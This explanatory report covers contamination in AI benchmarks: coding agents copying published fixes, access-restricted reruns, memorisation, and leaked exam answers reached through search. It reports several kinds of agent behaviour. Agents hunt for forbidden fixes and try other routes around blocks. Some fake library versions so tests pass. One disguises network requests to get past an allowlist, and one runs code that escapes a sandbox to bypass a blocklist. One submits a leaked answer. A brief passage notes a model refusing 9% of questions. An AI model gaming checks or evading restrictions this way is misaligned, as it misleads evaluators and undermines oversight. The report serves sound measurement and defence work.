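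Nearly every model searched for the fix on some tasks. They often tried to write their own fix first and began searching when they got stuck. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working on a Linux networking bug, reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at the base commit and that the copy might still contain the fix. It searched for hidden commits, tried to reach the kernel's website and looked through the machine's package files. It found nothing and returned to its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had once fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download the newer code. When that failed, it worked out a repair from the files it had.

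On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash showed at least one of the listed behaviours on nine, and Kimi K2.7 on only one. Across all 20 tasks, Gui recorded one case for Claude Opus 4.8, on the same task as Kimi K2.7's. That task was to repair FFmpeg's build configuration, and Gui considers inspecting installed packages normal for such a repair.

More models tended to search on harder tasks. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a file header and adding a file-type label. But Gui measured difficulty by how much results varied between repeated attempts, so a task that models always fail would score as low as one they always solve. The finding therefore applies mainly to tasks near the limit of what the models can do.

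Gui interprets the searching as a "learned shortcut". Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The training tasks, like those in SWE-bench, often come from public repositories. If some of these tasks left the fix in the repository's history, models that found it would have passed the tests, and training would have reinforced the searching. Models could then keep searching even in a test where the fix cannot be found.

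There is some evidence for this from training. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around the block. In 2025, a SWE-bench maintainer also suggested that training might explain why only recent models exploited the leak.

Gui's experiment cannot confirm the explanation because it examined finished models, not their training. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on tasks that leak the fix and one on tasks that don't, and compare how often each searched. Models could also have learned the behaviour from human programmers, who routinely check whether a newer version has already fixed a bug. Whatever its origin, instructions can reduce it. When Ludwig and colleagues told agents to develop their own solution and named the forbidden sources, attempts to find the published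 fix on SWE-bench Multilingual fell to between 9.4% and 14.2% of runs.

The design also limits how far Gui's results apply to agents in general. The study includes no GPT or Qwen models. Gui chose the tasks because they were hard enough to trigger the behaviour, so the results overstate how often agents would search on an ordinary benchmark. Agents that could not edit files or run a trial repair may have had more reason to look elsewhere. The published results combine the three runs for each model and task, which hides whether a model searched every time or only once. There was no fix to find, so the study cannot measure how much searching would have raised a score.

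Superconductor found much less searching than Gui did. When it closed the same routes by removing later history and blocking GitHub, then reran its benchmark, only two agents tried to fetch more history. But its test differed from Gui's in that its tasks were not selected to trigger searching, its agents could edit the code, and it used a different mix of models. It also reported only attempts to fetch history, whereas Gui counted searches of the whole machine.

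The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are harder to reconcile. Gui concludes from a single harmless case that recent Claude models no longer have the problem reported for earlier ones. But Jain found that Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes in most of its SWE-bench Pro runs, which used maximum reasoning effort and left the web and history open. Opus 4.8 may search only when success seems likely, or Gui's read-only setup and instructions may have discouraged it. Testing Opus 4.8 in Gui's harness with the network open would help distinguish between these explanations.

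## How much do coding scores fall when history and the network are closed?

An audit can count how often an agent finds the published fix, but that count can overstate how much access raises the score, because the agent might have repaired some of those bugs without help. Measuring the access gap requires a paired rerun, in which the same system attempts the same tasks under a second access condition. Cursor did this for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, and also reports results for three models on SWE-bench Pro.

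### Cursor's reruns

Cursor's restricted harness replaces the repository's history with a single new commit before the agent starts, then restores the original history for grading so that the tests run as usual. It also blocks all network connections except those to addresses on an allowlist. The list contains package registries, the servers from which tools such as pip download software, so the agent can still install the project's dependencies.

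With history and the network closed, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a loss of about 100 of the 731 tasks. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, or about 150 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, but its score fell by much less than that, presumably because it could solve many of those tasks unaided.

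The gaps on SWE-bench Multilingual were smaller. These are seven of the 18 entries that Jain lists, with the effort setting in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary harness (%) | Restricted harness (%) | Access gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09 | 79.26 | 3.8 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
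| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

The restriction changes the order of the models. Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the ordinary harness (79.15% to 76.33%) but trails it by 4.5 points in the restricted harness (71.60% to 76.06%). Among all 18 entries, Composer drops from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from fifteenth to eighth.

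Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5 and has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Jain prefers because it uses non-public code. Evidence that public benchmarks are unreliable makes CursorBench look better. But Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on Pro of any model in the study, so it seems unlikely that Cursor arranged the reruns to favour its own model.

### Chance and lost help

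Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran models on SWE-bench Verified with nothing changed. Two runs of the same system typically disagreed on about 6 to 13% of tasks, depending on the model and the tasks. At that rate, chance alone could easily produce a difference between two single runs of three or four points on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, and two to three points on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

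Jain does not say how many runs are behind each score. Even if there was only one, the gaps of 14.1 and 20.7 points on Pro are far too large to be chance, and so are the largest gaps on Multilingual. But GPT-5.5's 1.1-point gap at medium effort could be chance, and so could Composer's 2.8-point lead in the ordinary harness, although the 7.3-point swing is harder to explain that way. All 18 gaps are positive, which suggests that closing access usually lowers scores, even though some of the gaps are too small to be conclusive individually.

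The drop in scores may not come entirely from agents being unable to look up the fix. Without the web, an agent can't read a library's documentation, and without the old commits it can't check why someone wrote a line the way they did. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some bug reports contain links or images that the agent cannot open offline, so it may not get the full description of the problem.

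Opus 4.6 worked under the same restrictions and lost almost nothing, so these handicaps can't have mattered much to that model. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on Pro, while Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Newer models may make better use of documentation and lose more without it, but most of the difference is more likely due to agents no longer being able to look up fixes. If some agents still found fixes through the package registries, even the restricted scores are too high.

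### Newer models, more effort and different prompts

Restricting access shrinks the apparent progress between model generations. At maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness but only 6.0 points higher in the restricted one, a reduction of about 60%. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6, which is small enough to be due to chance.

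The restricted harness also shrinks the apparent benefit of reasoning effort, the setting for how much work a model puts into a task. Moving Opus 4.8 from high to maximum effort added 8.1 points in the ordinary harness and 2.8 in the restricted one. A developer deciding whether the extra computation is worth paying for could reach a different conclusion depending on the harness.

However, the gap doesn't rise steadily with effort. For Opus 4.8, it fell from 5.2 points at low effort to 4.0 at medium and 3.8 at high, then rose to 8.2 and 9.1 at the top two settings. For Opus 4.7, the gap was largest at the second-highest setting. The GPT models had gaps of 1.1 to 3.8 points, with no increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

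Jain warns that the size of the gap also depends on the prompt, but gives no scores for a second prompt, so it isn't clear how much Cursor's instruction to keep working without stopping affects the gap.

A model that sometimes copies fixes can still show only a small gap. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, even though, according to VentureBeat, Datacurve had caught it and one other model copying fixes from the history. Opus 4.6 may have been able to solve most of those tasks without copying, or it may have searched less under Cursor's prompt.

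Jain concludes that lookups are far more common with newer models, which was true of the Claude models Cursor tested but not of later ones. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code hosts in only 32 of 642 runs (5%). Liu and Han found that Claude models fetched the published fix in 4 of 445 runs. Their published results cover two Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, both newer than Opus 4.8. The tasks and harnesses differed from Cursor's, so these results don't prove that Anthropic changed the behaviour, but a model's release date is a poor guide to its access gap.

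Training may better predict whether an agent looks for the solution. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) examined 24,000 runs by base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants or agents. Only 0.6% of the runs contained any attempt to use the network, and 0.07% appeared to seek the solution. This fits Gui's suggestion that agents learn the shortcut during reinforcement learning. The evidence is weak, though, because base models may also be worse at using the network for any purpose.

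### Evidence from other testers

Liu and Han came across the problem while comparing harnesses. In their early runs on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek and Qwen models had network access and fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs. In 310 of those 312, the models then edited a file. Of the runs that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

The agents decided when to search, so the two groups contain different tasks and the 25-point difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of web access. The benefit of searching was larger than 25 points if agents searched mostly when they were stuck, because those tasks were harder, and smaller if they searched mostly for well-known bugs that were easy to find and fix. Liu and Han discarded the scores from all runs with web access and repeated the work offline, blocking access at the network instead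 of relying on the prompt to keep agents offline.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) matches Cursor's design more closely. In this benchmark, agents write the rules of a video game, such as how a character climbs a step. The 23 largest tasks are set inside existing game projects, most of them public, and the agent must rebuild a part that the testers removed. The testers ran five combinations of model and harness on these tasks, with the network open and again with it closed. Four of the five retrieved the original source code when they could, and all four scored higher with the network open.

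With only 23 tasks, one extra success adds more than four points to the score, so this experiment can't measure the gap precisely. The instructions also differed slightly, because agents in the closed runs were told there was no internet. But the experiment extends Cursor's finding beyond bug fixes, since an agent can look up a missing feature just as it can a repair, as long as the finished project is public.

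CAIS offers a rougher comparison on SWE-Bench Pro. It ran three versions of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, with later history hidden and GitHub blocked, and compared the scores with OpenAI's own:

| Model | CAIS, restricted access (%) | OpenAI's reported score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.1 | 52.4 |

Differences of 0.3 to 3.7 points are about as large as expected from Cursor's results for GPT models. They could also come from chance or differences in setup, since two organisations ran the tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, CAIS's restricted score of 56.7% was higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, though CAIS chose its own harness for that run. That result would be unlikely if access to history and the network raised Opus 4.6's score by a large amount.

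### The locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues went further than Cursor when they revised SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026, after a frontier model had copied hundreds of fixes from GitHub. While the agent works, their allowlist permits connections only to the model's address. The network is open while the harness sets up the task, and it opens again for grading because the tests for 32 tasks have to download software. The task images contain no later history, and the agent has no web tools.

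The harness then saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. The original setup ran the tests in the container the agent had just used, so anything else the agent had altered could affect the grade. To demonstrate the weakness, Dan and colleagues wrote a program that received full marks without fixing anything, by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

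Closing the network removed one way to score without a proper solution but made another more tempting, so testing in fresh containers mattered more. Some agents needed a software library they could no longer download, so they made a fake version and put it in the machine's package store. Gemini 3.8 Flash did something of this kind on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling each faked a library version too. The tests passed in the agent's own container, where the fake was present, and failed in the fresh one.

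Even so, scores under the locked protocol are high. The last column covers a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks on which at least two of five model families had failed:

| System | All 642 tasks (%) | Hard subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-SWE-agent | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Inkling in mini-SWE-agent | 89.9 | 56.9 |
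| Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent | 87.2 | 52.9 |

These results show that the best agents can pass nearly all of the tasks without looking anything up during the run. Dan and colleagues did not publish matching scores with the network open, so the results don't measure the access gap. For Opus 5, that gap could be at most 0.6 points, because the model already scores 99.4%. An open-network rerun of Haiku 5.5 or Inkling would be more informative.

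### Why old and new Pro scores can't be subtracted

Subtracting a V2 score from an older Pro score is not a reliable way to estimate the effect of closing the network. For Opus 5, subtracting 99.4% from the 79.2% that Anthropic reported gives a gap of about −20 points, which would imply that losing internet access made the model much better at programming.

The tasks changed too much for this calculation to work. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. The remaining 251 have a revised grading program. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the original Pro tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

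Many of the repairs turn unfair failures into passes. In one task, the agent must list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test checked for the name "Sample", but the instructions left out the step of removing the ".app" ending, so agents answered "Sample.app" and failed. No system that Dan and colleagues tried on the original version solved it. After they added the missing instruction, all five systems did.

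This kind of fault also affects how to interpret Cursor's gap on the original tasks. An agent that copied the published fix would have passed the Mac task even with the old instructions, because the fix contains the detail they left out. Looking up fixes is therefore especially useful on faulty tasks, where a reasonable repair can fail. Some of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost may come from such tasks, and those points would be a poor measure of its programming ability. Finding out how many would require a task-by-task comparison or a paired rerun on the repaired set.

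### What an allowlist should contain

With a blocklist, a tester has to think of every place where the agent might find the fix. CAIS's blocklist of five GitHub addresses leaves the rest of the web open, including any copies of the benchmark on other sites. An allowlist blocks those copies even if the tester doesn't know about them, but the tester has to think of everything the agent legitimately needs.

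Closing the network can stop ordinary software from working. OpenCode, one of the harnesses Liu and Han tested, downloads a search program the first time an agent uses it. The download failed offline, so they installed the program in advance. Otherwise, OpenCode would have been at a disadvantage in the closed runs for a reason unrelated to looking up fixes. Cursor avoids some of these problems by allowing access to package registries, but an agent could then download a release that already contains the fix. Allowing access only to the model's address removes that risk if the tester installs everything else beforehand. The tester still has to enforce this restriction carefully. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, Gemini disguised a request for a Go package as traffic to the model, and the harness refused it.

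Testers also differ in how much history they remove. Cursor removes all of it. Superconductor deletes only what came after the base commit, so that agents can study earlier changes as a programmer would. If the deletion is complete, this also keeps agents from finding the fix in the history, while preserving more of the ordinary context. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* instead forbids two common git commands for reading history. Where the harness cannot disable them, the testers mark a successful run as failed if the agent used either one. An agent that wrote its own fix but used one of these commands to look at an old commit would therefore fail, so the score could be too low.

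A closed network is also the wrong choice for some coding benchmarks. *BeyondSWE* (2026) includes tasks that need knowledge from outside the repository. It uses its own harness with search because commercial products combine search with their own prompts and tools, which makes the effect of access hard to isolate.

### Fixes the model remembers

None of these restrictions removes a fix from the model's memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details they should not have known. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and the exact wording of a code comment. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and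 fix from its identification number alone.

Recall, like a lookup, can also help a model pass an unfair test. One Django task requires a setting called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1 and reasoned that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI found that such contamination was much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

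Researchers have also looked for memorisation by withholding the code. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) gave two Claude Sonnet models only the text of a bug report and asked which files needed changing. The models named all the right files for about 64% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but only 12% of bugs from five other popular Python projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These results show that the models knew the benchmark's projects unusually well, but the tests don't measure how many points that knowledge adds to an agent's score.

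Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring how far scores fall. They disguised each SWE-bench Verified task by rewording the bug report, renaming the project's files and functions, and rearranging or rewriting some of the code. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The bug stayed the same, and a program translated the agent's commands back to the real names. Scores fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks they chose for the strongest signs of memorisation, so this result probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark.

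The disguise might simply have made the code harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without it. If the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, so the check supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. The drop also combines the effects of remembering particular fixes and of knowing a project such as Django in general, which many programmers do too and few people would call cheating.

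Similarity between an agent's patch and the real fix is an imperfect measure of memorisation. *PatchBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, a set of security flaws. When the model was given only the code around each flaw, 8.3% of its patches were similar enough to the developers' fixes to count as memorised. When it worked as an agent in Codex, the figure was 22.0%. Seeing more of the project may have helped the agent recall more fixes, or it may have led the agent to the same fixes independently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) ran a comparable check on its own code restructuring and test-writing tasks and found no sign of word-for-word recall in the solutions that passed. Such a check can rule out wholesale copying from memory, but it could miss a model that recalls only which file to change or which setting to add.

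## What does "with tools" mean on Humanity's Last Exam?

Developers often publish two scores for Humanity's Last Exam, one for the model reasoning alone and one for the model with access to tools, which usually include web search.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
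| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's September card. The scores for Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 come from its June card. Anthropic copied the Google and OpenAI figures from published results and did not give their tool settings. Both of those models are now at least a generation old. Anthropic left the exam's cells blank for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in July and September. The DeepSeek scores come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects developers' results. DeepSeek ran the model at maximum effort but did not specify the tools. The same page lists a Meta model at 61.0% with tools, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting.

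Comparing one model's score with tools to another's score without them can hide a large difference between the models. Opus 4.8 with tools (57.9%) scores about the same as Fable 5 without them (57.8%), but Fable 5 leads by 8.0 points when neither has tools and by 5.9 when both do. Such a comparison can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 with tools scores 2.4 points more than Opus 4.8 without them, although Opus 4.8 is ahead when both have tools and when neither does.

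The ranking depends on whether the models are compared with or without tools. Opus 4.8 leads DeepSeek's model by 7.1 points without tools and trails it by 2.1 with them. DeepSeek's model may search better, may have had more to gain from tools because it had less built-in knowledge, or may have had looser access rules. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a description of its tools.

### Why Fable 5 has several scores

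Fable 5's scores differ from card to card:

| Card | Name in the table | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| July | Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| September | Fable 5/Mythos 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking company, recorded this fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its collection, mostly on science questions from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53% in Artificial Analysis's run.

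Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 6.6 points with tools, so falling back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions should lower the score by about 0.6 points. That matches the difference between Mythos 5's 64.5% and Fable 5's 63.9%. Without tools, the same rough calculation predicts a loss of 0.8 points, but Fable 5 scored 2.5 points less than Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 may do especially badly on the flagged questions without a search engine, or something else may have changed between the two tests.

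In September, Anthropic listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single column and did not specify which version produced the exam scores. The 57.8% score is between the earlier scores for the two versions, but the 63.8% score is below both, so Anthropic can't simply have copied the old figures.

Opus 5's scores also changed, and it has only one version, so a difference between versions can't explain the change. Anthropic reported 56.3% without tools and 64.7% with them in July, against 56.6% and 63.6% in September. The gain from tools shrank from 8.4 points to 7.0. An average of five trials on 2,500 questions has a standard error of at most about 0.4 points from variation between runs, so the 1.1-point fall in the score with tools is larger than chance would usually produce. Anthropic tightened its web access rules between the two cards, which is a plausible cause if it retested Opus 5 under the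 new rules.

### What the tools are

In the September test with tools, Fable 5.1 had web search, page fetching, code execution and "programmatic tool calling", in which the model writes a program that calls the other tools. Such a program can, for example, run twenty searches in a loop and keep only the results that contain a certain word.

These tools help with different questions. An agent might consult an anatomy paper to find how many tendons attach to a hummingbird's bone, where running code would help little. A short program could count the arrangements that satisfy a mathematical rule by trying every case, without web access. Because the tools include code execution, the gains in the first table do not reflect internet access alone.

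Separating the effects of code and search would take four runs of the same model: with no tools, with code only, with search only and with both. Anthropic reports only the runs with no tools and with both. Han and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of search. They ran agents with and without it, and the score of one, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam with search. But the agents date from mid-2025, and the experiment had no matching run with code. We therefore don't know how much of Fable 5.1's 4.1-point gain comes from the web.

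The gain may also be small because the model has already memorized many of the answers. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, well over a year after the exam was published, and may include copies of its questions. Looking up a memorized answer doesn't raise the score, so a small gain doesn't prove that a model's score is free of contamination.

Another condition is the token budget, the total amount of text a model may read and write during a question. Anthropic capped it at one million tokens in both September configurations, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gain from tools. Differences in budget do complicate comparisons with older models. According to a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, that model had up to three million tokens with tools, and its harness condensed the transcript every 50,000 tokens so that the search could continue. Mythos 5 had a third of that budget,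 and its transcript wasn't condensed.

In the June card, Mythos Preview scores 64.7% with tools and the newer Mythos 5 scores 64.5%. Without tools, Mythos 5 leads by 2.2 points. Its smaller budget could account for its lower score with tools, so that score alone doesn't show that Mythos 5 is slightly worse at research.

In June, Anthropic noted that outsiders could not reproduce its no-tools results through the public service, because some questions took longer than the service's one-hour limit.

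### Text-only scores

Two scores obtained with the same tools may still cover different questions, because some developers report a score on just the 2,158 text-only questions, even for models that can read images.

There is no fixed conversion between a text-only score and a full one. Zoom AI lists Grok 4 Heavy at 50.7% on the text-only set and 44.4% on the full set. If both scores come from the same run, the model answered only about 5% of the 342 image questions correctly. A model that did about equally well on image and text questions would have almost the same score on both sets.

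Han and colleagues introduce the exam as a set of 2,500 questions and then compare Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7% with web search to Grok 4's 25.4% offline, but the two scores don't both cover the full set. If they did, the gap would be 19 points instead of 25. Even that gap wouldn't measure the effect of tools alone, because Grok 4 Heavy uses several agents on each question.

### Exam answers on Hugging Face

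Han and colleagues work at Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety. In August 2025, they coined the term "search-time contamination" for cases where a search agent retrieves a page that contains both the test question and its answer. In one of their examples, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, detected that the listed answer was different, and submitted the listed one.

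Users have to request access to the exam's official copy on Hugging Face. But anyone with access can upload an open copy, and several people had. Some of these copies also lacked the canary string, a unique piece of text that benchmark makers include so that AI companies can find the data and exclude it from training.

The study covered three Perplexity agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Each took Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Han and colleagues logged the address of every source an agent retrieved and flagged a question if one of them was on Hugging Face and contained the benchmark's name. These are the shares of questions they flagged:

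| Benchmark | Sonar Pro (%) | Sonar Reasoning Pro (%) | Sonar Deep Research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36 | 3.44 | 3.36 |
| SimpleQA | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| GPQA | 2.34 | 1.90 | 4.15 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro was more than 10 points more accurate. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. On GPQA, the agents did no better on flagged questions than on others, probably because they didn't need the web for most of the questions they could solve.

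### What this means for the whole score

A drop of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by about half a point. For Sonar Pro, that is roughly 13 of the 2,500 questions. Even if the model had missed every flagged question without the leaked answers, its score would drop by at most 3.4 points.

Half a point is too little to explain most of the gains from tools. But it exceeds the 0.2-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the September with-tools row, so contamination of this size can change which of two close models ranks first.

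Copies of the exam probably don't account for most of the benefit these agents got from searching. Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before the exam's release, which can't contain the published exam. Scores fell somewhat, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above the scores with no search. The date filter depends on information that websites supply about their pages, so it may have let in some newer pages and excluded some older ones.

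The half-point estimate could be too low for several reasons. The detector checked only Hugging Face addresses, so it missed copies in papers, on blogs and on other sites. An agent blocked from Hugging Face could also find the same answer elsewhere, which would make the 15-point drop smaller than the true effect. And because the detector checked only a page's address, it may have flagged pages that mentioned the exam without giving the answer, which would make the measured drop smaller still.

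*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes this last distinction explicit by classifying each step of a search. At the mildest level, the search results include addresses that reveal a benchmark's name or a question's identifier before the agent opens any page. At the middle level, a page reveals some of the question's context, which narrows the search. At the most serious level, a page states the answer. One run can contain all three, for example when an agent notices a dataset's name in its results, opens the page and copies the answer.

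Unlike the agents Han and colleagues tested, current agents can follow links from page to page, write code to read a data file and search for longer. More copies of the exam have also had time to spread. Suppose an agent found answers to 10% of the questions and would otherwise have got 60% of those right. Copying all the answers it found would add four percentage points to its score, about as much as Fable 5.1 gained from all its tools.

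The estimate could also be too high for some agents. Han and colleagues also tested Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. That result may not apply to newer versions of the tools. A developer that now blocks Hugging Face has cut off the source the study measured, and the remaining contamination comes from sources the study did not count.

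### How Anthropic guards the exam

Anthropic describes several safeguards for the Fable 5.1 test, including a blocklist of sites known to discuss the exam. The blocklist applies to search as well as fetching, which matters because search results often include a short extract, where an agent could read an answer without opening the page.

The page-fetching tool is further restricted to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either in search results or as links on pages the agent has fetched. Anthropic introduced this restriction for security. In internal tests with an unrestricted tool, it found that a model could write an address that passed the model's own JavaScript to a public web service. The service would run the code outside Anthropic's sandbox, where the code could make any web request and bypass the blocklist.

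The restriction also stops an agent from entering the address of an exam copy that it remembers from training. But it can prevent legitimate research. A chemist who knows how a database forms its addresses can go straight to the entry for a compound, while the agent has to find a link to it first. Some of the fall in Opus 5's with-tools score between July and September could come from this inconvenience rather than less contamination.

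After the test, Claude Opus 5 reads every transcript and flags runs that seem to have taken an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic grades confirmed cases as wrong. Its account of the exam doesn't include the number of cases, so readers can't tell how much the blocklist missed. For a rough sense of scale, in February 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more answers.

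The reviewer has changed with almost every card, from Opus 4.6 in June to Opus 4.8 in July and Opus 5 in September. A better reviewer may catch more copying and so lower a new model's score relative to an older one's, unless Anthropic reviews the older model's transcripts again.

### How blocklists age

Anthropic's blocklist for the exam grew from 54 entries in July to 73 in September, less than six weeks later. Many of the additions block ways around earlier entries. The July list blocked Hugging Face and one mirror, a site that copies its content under another address, and the September list blocks seven mirrors. In July, Anthropic blocked a single saved page on a web-archiving service, and in September it blocked all seven of the service's addresses.

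Other new entries are services that can lead an agent to the exam, though they don't hold it themselves. Google's page translator and a service that converts web pages into plain text for AI models let an agent read a blocked page through a different address. Search engines for computer code let it find copies of the exam in public repositories.

The July list also included the exam paper's identification number and the address of the exam's official GitHub repository. The September list has neither, though it includes several related project pages. Anthropic may have moved the missing entries to another filter, but it doesn't explain the change.

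A blocklist can also block too much. Anthropic said in July that its filter rejects any web address containing a listed string. The July entries for Scale AI's website included punctuation that limited them to that site. The September entry is just the site's name, so under the same matching rule it would also block the website of Tailscale, an unrelated networking company. Blocking all of Hugging Face removes documentation that could help with machine learning questions.

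Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters because each will miss something. Besides blocking addresses, a tester can search the retrieved text for the exam question's wording, which would catch an exact copy on an unblocked site. A translated or reworded copy would still get through, so they also suggest having models or people read the transcripts.

Developers don't share a common list of blocked sites. Anthropic publishes its full list, whereas DeepSeek reports its score of 60.0% without describing the tools or any blocked sites. Even if two developers adopted the same list on the same day, their search providers might have indexed different copies of the exam, so the list would block more copies for one developer than for the other.

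## What does a BrowseComp score measure when searching the web is the task?

SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam can still be useful tests when the tester closes the network. But BrowseComp measures how well an agent searches the web, and without the web an agent can only answer from memory or guess, so developers leave it open. Agents with the same permission to use the web may still work under very different conditions.

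### Unequal conditions on the open web

One BrowseComp question asks for the title of a publication about food traditions and science. The clues include that one of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another holds a PhD. An agent can check these clues on the publication's page, a college's staff page and a research institute's website. The question becomes harder for every agent tested afterwards if the college deletes its staff page, and easier if someone posts the question online with its answer.

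*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) uses this question as an example and argues that live-web scores are not fairly comparable. Besides the changing pages, it cites search engines, whose owners don't disclose how they rank results and can change the ranking at any time.

The choice of search engine can greatly affect a score, as it did in Parallel's tests of GPT-5.4. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a browsing benchmark about Korea, found that the effect also depends on the model. When Exa's search replaced Perplexity's in an otherwise unchanged agent, Gemma-4-31B-it lost 12 points and K-EXAONE gained 3, so no fixed adjustment could convert scores from one engine to the other. But the effect is not always large. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) ran one agent with Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl on a different set of hard questions and found similar accuracy, although the engines supplied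 different evidence.

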